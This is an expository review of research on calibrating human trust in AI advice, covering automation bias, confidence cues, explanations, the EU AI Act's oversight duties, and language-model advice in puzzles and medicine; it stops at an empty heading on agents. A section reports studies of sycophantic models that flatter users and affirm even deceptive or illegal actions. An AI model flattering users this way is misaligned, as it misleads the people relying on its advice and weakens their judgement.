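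The measure also includes losses that better trust could not prevent. In the example of 100 two-way choices, someone who sided with the correct party in every disagreement would still get 6 cases wrong because both parties did, and this definition would count those errors as miscalibration. An algorithm that avoids such errors acts as a third adviser, and users would have to learn when to trust it.

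Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their method assumes immediate and accurate feedback about each decision. A judge who detains a defendant gets no such feedback. No one has yet shown the indicator to people while they were deciding, so its effect on their trust is unknown.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Every measure so far needs a right answer, or at least an agreed way to score the outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis raise the same difficulty for AI-generated text and images.

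In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol use this difficulty to argue against calibration as a general goal. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. A tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's measurement was justified, but that isn't enough to determine whether she made a good decision.

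Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction between small worlds and large worlds. In a small-world problem, such as a bet on a die, someone can list the possible outcomes, and their probabilities are known or knowable. In a large-world problem, some of the options, goals or outcomes are unknown and may be unknowable. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration depends on three assumptions that often fail in large worlds.

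It assumes that someone can say whether the advice was correct and that the standard for judging it is stable, although advice can change what a person wants or believes. The film ratings that moved towards a displayed prediction are a small example, because the viewers' own opinions were the standard for judging the recommender. It also assumes that the problem is already defined and that the only remaining question is whether to trust the recommendation. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to lift, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Relying on a tool is one way to handle uncertainty, and others include following a rule or proceeding in small steps.

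A defender of calibration could reply that the field only needs better definitions, such as those in Guo and colleagues' framework. As in the umbrella example, decision theory evaluates the hiker's choice by the chances she faced, so no one needs to know the outcome in advance, and her injury alone does not make the choice bad. If she cares about shelter as well as speed, a researcher can add shelter to the score.

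Benk and Sokol respond that the framework works only once someone has defined the problem, because it takes the possible payoffs and the best achievable result as known. They welcome Hullman and colleagues' evidence that many experiments leave the problem undefined, but object to the remedy. They argue that researchers who may criticise decisions only when they can calculate the best one will study simplified problems and leave out the decisions that matter most.

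Their answer is strongest on which options to consider. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. If the hiker leaned towards the right path and the tool recommended the left, the calculation would leave out waiting for the fog to lift. A researcher could add that option, but only after thinking of it, and thinking of it may be the hard part for the hiker.

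The answer is weaker on correctness, since many large decisions contain smaller claims that someone can check, such as whether the left path is shorter or has tree cover. If a hiker trusts the tool on distances more than its record warrants, existing measures can detect her error even if nobody can say which path she should have taken. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such problems. For larger ones, they propose judging the process by whether the person framed the problem around her own goals and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is difficult, partly because people find it absurd to call a choice successful when it ended in a head injury, and they offer no way to measure whether someone relied on a tool too much.

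## What has been tried to correct over-trust and under-trust

Most experiments on correcting people's trust use small, checkable problems. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for problems of this kind. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, users generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some experiments participants still trusted weak systems too much and strong ones too little.

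A remedy can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse. In the earlier example of 100 two-way choices, a person who always follows the stronger system gets 80 right and accepts its wrong answer in 14 of their 38 disagreements. Suppose a warning makes her reject its advice in half of those disagreements, chosen at random. She now accepts only 7 wrong answers, which halves her over-reliance, but she also rejects 12 right answers, so her score falls to 75. If she had rejected the same 7 wrong answers and only 3 right ones, her score would have risen to 84.

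### Showing how confident the system is

Many systems calculate a probability for each prediction. Showing it should help people follow the system when it is likely to be right and think harder when it is less likely to be, which they cannot do from an average accuracy figure.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores with people who were predicting others' incomes. The scores helped participants calibrate their trust, but better calibration was not enough to improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improvement also depends on whether the person knows something that makes up for the model's errors. Even if a user can tell which cases are hard for the system, deciding them herself doesn't help unless she does better on them than the system does.

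The score also has to be informative. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one experiment in which unreliable cues led to over-trust, and another in which showing probabilities did not help people judge the system. In some studies, the extra information increased users' workload.

Users can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), some participants worked with an overconfident AI, some with an underconfident one, and some with an AI that was less accurate when it was more confident. In every condition, participants became more accurate over the trials and better at telling good advice from bad. If a score of 90% always means 70% accuracy, it is as useful as a correct score of 70% once users have learned the conversion. But they can learn it only if they find out which predictions were right.

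*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied uncertainty displays with 51 drivers for ride and delivery services in four American cities. A scheduling tool recommended hours to work and estimated the driver's earnings from what others had earned in the same city at those times. Some drivers saw a single estimate for the week, and others saw one for each day. A third group saw a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, and a fourth saw the same range with more cautious wording about what a driver would earn "on average".

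Chen and colleagues expected the ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to errors, but trust rose. Finer estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it. One possible reason is that a range changes what counts as a mistake. If a driver earns $15 in an hour, an estimate of $20 looks wrong, but a range of $12 to $30 looks right. That is fair when the range accurately describes how much earnings vary, but a wide enough range will almost never look wrong. Because the same method produced the estimates in every group, the higher trust is an improvement only if drivers had trusted the tool too little before.

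Drivers also reported more trust on days when they thought their earnings had at least matched the estimate. In the statistical model, this difference starts at about half a point on a five-point scale, leaving aside the effect of the actual dollar difference. But trust rises by 0.13 points per day when earnings seem disappointing and by only 0.01 when they do not, so the difference disappears between the fourth and fifth days. It would be worrying if trust grew in a tool that kept disappointing people, but the rise may reflect dropout, since only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days and those who disliked the tool may have been most likely to leave.

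A language model's answers can carry finer cues. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) coloured every phrase in an answer according to a factuality score. Participants preferred this design, trusted it, and found the answers easier to check than plain text, but these results don't show that they caught more errors. Ojewale and colleagues (2026), cited in Benk and Sokol's *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, titled their study of visual uncertainty cues *More is not better*. Extra detail can stop being useful, since a reader who sees doubt marked on half the phrases still has to decide which ones to look up.

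A simple verbal cue may be enough to prompt people to check an answer. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate this checking. They report positive effects on user experience in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145.

### Explaining the recommendation

In principle, an explanation lets a person reject a recommendation when the reasoning behind it is bad. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which included the law-school test experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. They used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

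When an AI and a person are equally accurate on two-way choices, each is right in half of their disagreements, so accepting more of the AI's advice indiscriminately gains as many correct answers as it loses. This may explain why the results did not change. With a much better AI, the same explanations would have raised accuracy, and a researcher might have mistakenly credited them with improving people's judgement.

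Wischnewski and colleagues report mixed results for explanations. In one study, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, and in another they helped less as the task became harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that making a model more transparent left people less able to detect and correct its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information.

Explanations don't always increase confidence, though. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

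In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for correct answers all affected how much participants over-relied on the AI.

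Suppose the AI is right about a maze's exit four times out of five, a participant loses 10 points for a wrong answer, and she can detect any error by solving the maze herself. Checking saves her 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, so if she values the effort of solving the maze at 3 points, she will sensibly accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that draws the proposed route on the maze lets her see whether it crosses a wall. If she values the effort of looking at only 1 point, she will check. A long written description of the route might take as much effort to check as solving the maze, in which case she would still accept the answer unchecked. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 20 points would also make her check, even without an explanation.

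On this account, some people over-rely on an AI because they reasonably judge that checking its answers isn't worth the effort, even though they may know exactly how often it is wrong. This also helps explain why so many AI explanations fail to reduce over-reliance. A coloured map on a mammogram shows which areas influenced the software, but the radiologist still has to work out whether the tissue there is cancerous.

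According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify a language model's incorrect answers, but citations can also increase trust when the support behind them is weak. Perhaps the effect depends on whether people open the links, which make answers easier to check, or take the citations themselves as proof.

### Making people think first

Another approach makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt intuitive reasoning when people make a decision so that they think more analytically.

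In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so the people most prone to over-reliance may benefit least.

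Asking people to commit to an answer first could also cause under-reliance, as it may have done in Dzindolet's experiments. A designer should therefore measure both how much correct advice and how much wrong advice people reject after the change.

The improvement in decisions also has to justify the extra time. Suppose a forced pause adds 30 seconds to each of 100 decisions and raises the number of correct ones from 80 to 84. The pauses take 50 minutes in total, or 12.5 minutes for each additional correct decision. A hospital might gladly accept this for cancer diagnoses, while a shop sorting customer emails might not. The same calculation applies to approval prompts for autonomous agents.

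A system can burden people less by interrupting them only when they seem to be relying on it too much or too little. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which a cue appeared when a user followed a system whose current accuracy was low, or ignored one whose current accuracy was high. Participants who received these cues did better than those who continuously saw information about the system's performance. But the method requires a good estimate of the system's current accuracy. If the system is wrong without any sign of difficulty, the cue won't appear when people most need it, and they may take its absence as reassurance, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their silent alarm.

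### Telling people what the system gets wrong

Advance disclosure takes less time than repeated interruptions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested it in October 2025 with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who rated 15 predictions by an AI that assesses skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the result.

Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw confident predictions, doubtful ones, or one of each. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

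This disclosure had a limited effect. The researchers compared participants' ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Calibration differed clearly between the last group and the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust in individual predictions, and on four for estimates of accuracy. A general trust questionnaire showed no clear difference after allowing for participants' earlier attitudes. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or doubtful, and there was no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

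The set of predictions that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, compared with about 3% for the introductory material. The researchers conclude that experience with the system matters more than advance information. But the comparison may exaggerate the role of experience, because some of the benchmarks depended on the set. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, people who saw a set that was 70% accurate would have looked perfectly calibrated, while those who saw a 50% accurate set would have been off by 20 points. The set would then explain all the variation even if nobody had learned anything from it. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so any effect on their decisions is unknown.

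Information about a specific fault seems to be more useful. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results from an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, whose participants supervised four unmanned aircraft. Software on each aircraft classified images, and participants could look at an image themselves before deciding whether the software was right. For some participants, the software was right only 70% of the time on one aircraft and always right on the other three. For the rest, it was always right on all four.

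When one aircraft was faulty, participants who knew about the fault made more accurate decisions than those who did not. Participants who had to discover the fault themselves rated the faulty aircraft about as trustworthy as the other aircraft. The information therefore helped people distinguish the faulty aircraft from the others, which they had not learned to do from experience.

It also had a drawback, because participants who knew that one aircraft was faulty checked the three perfect ones more often than participants who knew that all four were perfect. Muir and Moray had seen distrust spread between functions of a single component, and here it spread between separate machines. In a related study, combining feedback on the system's performance with practice on realistic scenarios produced the best checking behaviour.

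Telling people about a system's limits can help even when it also raises their trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Khastgir and colleagues, who told drivers what an automated vehicle could and could not do. Trust increased in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, but drivers of the less capable one had fewer accidents. Average trust alone might have made the intervention look like a failure. Presumably the drivers had learned when to take over, which mattered more than how highly they rated the vehicle.

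### Winning back users after a failure

Most of these remedies aim mainly to reduce over-trust. Research on under-trust often looks at how to repair trust after a system has made a mistake. Some systems apologise, promise to do better or explain what went wrong. Results differ on which of these works in the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed. In one, an apology restored trust better than a denial, while in another, promises and explanations worked better than an apology alone. Two others found that apologies had no effect. An apology is not evidence that anyone has fixed the fault, so any trust it restores may be undeserved.

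Giving people some control over a model's forecasts is a more promising way to reduce algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants adjust an imperfect model's forecasts. Participants were much more likely to choose the model, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly, and this made their own forecasts more accurate. They were also more likely to believe that the model was superior. Tight limits on adjustments are safer because people who can freely change a good forecast can make it much less accurate.

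### Comparing the remedies

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to correct how much people rely on language models. Their 400 participants answered law-school test questions or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a model's advice. One version of the advice added a disclaimer about relying on it, another highlighted its uncertain parts, and a third left out the explicit answer so that people had to work it out from the rest.

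The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because participants also rejected more good advice, as in the example of the warning that lowered a score from 80 to 75. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. Leaving out the answer helped people stick to their own correct answers on both tasks, but they took much longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and participants liked it less, unlike those who saw coloured phrases in the study by Do and colleagues.

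Participants' confidence also rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice. People in this position are unlikely to notice that they need correction, so designers cannot expect them to ask for it.

The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues covers 96 papers on remedies including cues, training, explanations and feedback. It left out studies that only tried to raise trust and kept those that compared trust with what the system could do. Even among these, results were mixed for almost every kind of remedy. Updated information about reliability worked better than a fixed figure, which makes sense for systems whose accuracy changes. None of the papers reported a field study, only two concerned medicine, and few recruited experts.

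*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, uses a harder test. It compares people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.23), although it did better than people without AI. Similarly, the warned user in the earlier example scores 75, which is better than the 70 she would get alone but worse than the system's 80.

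Combining a person with an AI tended to lower performance when the AI alone did better than the person alone, and to raise it when the person did better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content, though far fewer experiments examined content. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no clear difference on average.

Some explanations and confidence displays may still be useful despite that average. If some make advice easier to check and others only make it more persuasive, their effects can cancel out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that support must suit both the task and the evidence people have for evaluating the AI's output. For example, a drawn route helps people check the solution to a maze because they can see whether it crosses a wall, but a drawing would not help an admissions officer check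 a prediction of how a student will perform in two years.

### Awareness and override in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these remedies compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on that output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

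These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The evidence that awareness alone prevents automation bias is weak. In Skitka's second experiment, the word "Verify" made no difference, and teaching participants about both kinds of error reduced only one of them. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer helped on one of two tasks. Kovach's participants were no more accurate when they knew the system's overall accuracy.

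The evidence is better for the duty to help people understand a system's limitations, at least when the information is specific. Walliser's participants knew which aircraft was faulty, and Khastgir's drivers knew what their vehicle could not do. These experiments support telling people where the system fails and letting them practise on those cases, although a provider could satisfy the awareness requirement with a general warning about automation bias.

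When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs caught no more of the aid's errors than individuals did, which is a reason for caution about relying on a second reviewer. However, those pairs worked as a crew, and the Act requires separate checks. Separate reviewers could still make the same mistake if they see the same misleading match.

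Letting people override the system has a similar weakness. Most of the judges in Angelova's bail study used this power badly. Hotline staff in Allegheny County used it better because they had their own evidence about each family. An overseer who sees only a score has no such evidence for deciding when to reject it.

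## Language models and agents as recommenders

A bail score or a mark on an X-ray answers one question that its designers chose. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, will answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose and give reasons. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) contrasts this with advice from human experts, who often show some doubt and sometimes admit that they don't know. These signs of doubt prompt listeners to question the advice. A chatbot's answers contain few of them, so its tone is about equally confident whether or not the model is accurate on the subject.

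### What readers can tell from an answer

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option. Researchers can treat these probabilities as the model's confidence, but chatbots don't normally display them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers.

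The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers. In the first experiment, the answers came with the model's ordinary explanations. Some participants saw academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

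One of the two measures Steyvers and colleagues used was calibration error. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in half of the answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in the rest, of which 50% are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so her calibration error is 20 points. Participants had a much larger calibration error than the models did, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy.

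The second measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Using the model's own confidence | Using participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could recover little of it from the explanations. This result is firmer than the one about overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence about equally, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who correctly believed a model usually did better than this would have looked overconfident. The second measure avoids this problem because adding the same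 amount to every estimate would not change it.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants lowered their estimates when an explanation included a phrase such as "I am not sure". They had the most confidence in long explanations, less in short ones, and the least in a bare sentence of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes, as they scored 54% on the second measure with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence.

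The researchers then kept only the estimates where the phrase matched the model's own confidence. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

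When a question has four options, it can be sensible to choose an answer that is probably wrong. If the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, the other three have an average chance of 20%, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject should pick the model's answer if she has to pick one. But she should also know that its chance of being right is 40%, because outside an experiment she could look the answer up or put off the decision.

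### Agreement and flattery

People may also trust a chatbot because it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too much. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

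In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers from a less flattering model. They also trusted the sycophantic model's capability and integrity more. The greater trust in its capability is more troubling, since agreeing with someone requires no skill.

Agreement is evidence only if the adviser might have disagreed. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person in 70, and their mistakes are independent, then when they agree on a two-way choice they are right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. If the system instead repeats the person's opinion half the time, at random, agreement raises the chance that she is right from 70% to only 78%. If it always repeats her opinion, the chance stays at 70%. A user who still takes agreement to mean a 90% chance of being right has counted her own opinion twice, as does a radiologist who treats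 an AI's reading of the same shadow as new evidence.

The system that repeats her opinion half the time disagrees with her half as often as the original system, but its disagreement is equally informative. In both cases, disagreement counts 4 to 1 against her opinion. A user who values the flattering system for its support may dismiss the replies that would help her most.

More flattery does not always produce more trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants rated neutral or mildly approving replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the flattery became obvious. Participants also did not find the most flattering replies the warmest. Moderate agreement, which readers can mistake for competence, may therefore be a greater danger to calibration than overt flattery.

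In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to an ordinary model, a version instructed to be objective, or one of two sycophantic versions. The ordinary model received the highest average trust rating, 4.26, compared with 3.73 for the objective version. Participants were also more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective version, which could be a benefit if they had been too confident. But if people trust a model less because it is candid, the drop in trust is unrelated to its accuracy, and a developer who trains models to earn high ratings will have an incentive to make them agree with users.

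### Adopting a confident wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but many people would say 20. In the first study, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

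Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of those people would have made the same tempting mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it is an average over everyone who could have used the chatbot, including people who ignored it. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

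Even so, access to this error-prone chatbot did not lower average accuracy. If the chatbot gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, participants who had it would solve about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for the others, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 without it. Confidence was not clearly lower among participants who had received more wrong answers.

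Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire consulted the chatbot more, and their odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. They filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, though, so their experience of the chatbot may have affected their scores.

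Some of this trust may have been reasonable before the experiment began. A participant whose usual chatbot solves such puzzles reliably would expect the same from this one, and so over-trust it, because nobody had warned her that it would be wrong half the time.

In the second study, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle.

| Puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
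|---|---|---|
| People who used the chatbot once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| People who used it more, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| People who used it more, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Average of the two rows above | 50.2% | 41.7% |

Frequent users of the chatbot did about as well overall as people who worked alone when time was unlimited, and nearly 8 points better under time pressure. So relying often on an unreliable chatbot can be worthwhile when the alternative is a rushed guess. The comparison is rough because participants chose how often to use the chatbot.

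In the third study, some of the 450 participants received a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still adopted most of it. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. The study does not show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, and people who use a chatbot outside a laboratory rarely get such immediate feedback.

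### Trained physicians and flawed diagnoses

Puzzles are unfamiliar to most people, and someone with relevant expertise should be harder to mislead. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

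According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

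The trial shows that physicians who had taken the course could still be misled by bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group that worked without the model, so the physicians with flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone, like Shaw and Nave's participants under time pressure. Three planted errors in six cases is also probably a higher rate than a physician expects from a useful tool.

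*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, describes the aim as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. Physicians therefore need some sign of which recommendations to examine, and an error in fluent prose may not provide one.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

People can also get poor results with a model that does well on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems to treat as their own, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. For each problem, participants named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3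 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used any source they liked, most often an internet search or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

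Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Model users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

The models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases on their own but in only about 69 of 100 in conversation, partly because participants left out important details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' mistakes also contributed to the gap. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

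The other loss came after the conversations. Relevant conditions appeared in about 69 conversations but in at most about 34 final answers. Participants would have scored about twice as high by copying down every suggestion. However, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of them were correct, so the loss may not simply be under-reliance. Participants tried to choose, but only 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, slightly better than a random selection from the suggestions.

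Better calibrated trust would not have recovered the details that participants left out. The experiment also shows how easily a user can calibrate her trust to the wrong figure. The 95% accuracy in identifying conditions was measured on complete descriptions written by doctors, while a model's accuracy for her depends partly on what she types. The table also shows that a model that nearly always named a relevant condition was much less reliable about what to do. A user impressed by the diagnosis may trust the advice that follows it just as much, in which case her trust lacks functional specificity.

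Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Patients simulated by another language model also did better than the real participants. But the participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. The three models are old by 2026 standards, and a newer one might ask for the missing details.

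### When two models agree

The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) made far fewer mistakes. In two tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI partners from a pool of 16. In one type of round, the team gave its own answer, saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of two AI partners, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' initial answers were right in 42.8% of cases, and their final answers were right in 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4%, and always picking the better one would have scored 77.6%. When a team was wrong and help was available, it failed to use it in 3.9% of cases. When a team was right at first, the AI partners misled it in 1.7% of cases. These rates are approximate because the counts behind them add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions.

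Several differences may explain why the teams did so much better than Shaw and Nave's participants. The teams were made up of experts who discussed each answer, always committed to one before seeing the advice, and learned from their results as they played. Their AI partners' mistakes arose naturally, whereas Shaw and Nave designed their AI's mistakes to match a common human error. The percentages also have different bases, since the 1.7% covers only cases where the team already had the right answer, while the 79.8% in the puzzle study includes people who had no idea of the answer.

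Teams were much more likely to switch answers when their two AI partners agreed. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When the two disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one partner was right.

Agreement deserves this weight if the partners' errors are independent. Suppose each partner is right 60% of the time, so both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%. On a two-way choice, two wrong answers always match, so an agreed answer is right 69% of the time (36/52). A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two wrong partners may give different ones. If their wrong answers match only one time in ten, an agreed answer is right 96% of the time. If they match half the time because the partners share training data or components, it is right 82% of the time. The user can't tell these cases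 apart from the agreement alone. Some of the AI partners in the tournaments combined several commercial models, so shared errors were quite possible.

The rule failed most clearly when one AI partner repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams then missed the right answer 64.5% of the time, which Gor and colleagues call confirmation bias. That figure comes from only 31 cases, and because the team started out wrong in all of them, they can't show how often the rule helped. By the paper's counts, an AI partner backed a team's correct answer in 604 cases, and the team gave up that answer in about 0.5% of them, so treating confirmation as reassurance was usually right. The paper is inconsistent about how often teams were misled when both AI partners agreed on a wrong answer. Its text puts the rate above 10%, but its table puts it at zero.

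Teams that used confidence scores to choose between the two AI partners were right little more than half the time, because a 90% from one partner did not mean the same as a 90% from the other. Teams also trusted explanations for partly superficial reasons. Quotations and overlap with the question's wording helped predict which explanation a team would choose, while sound reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better predictors of a correct answer. Evidence drawn from the clues in the question was one of the few features that predicted both the team's choice and a correct answer.

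### Letting an agent act

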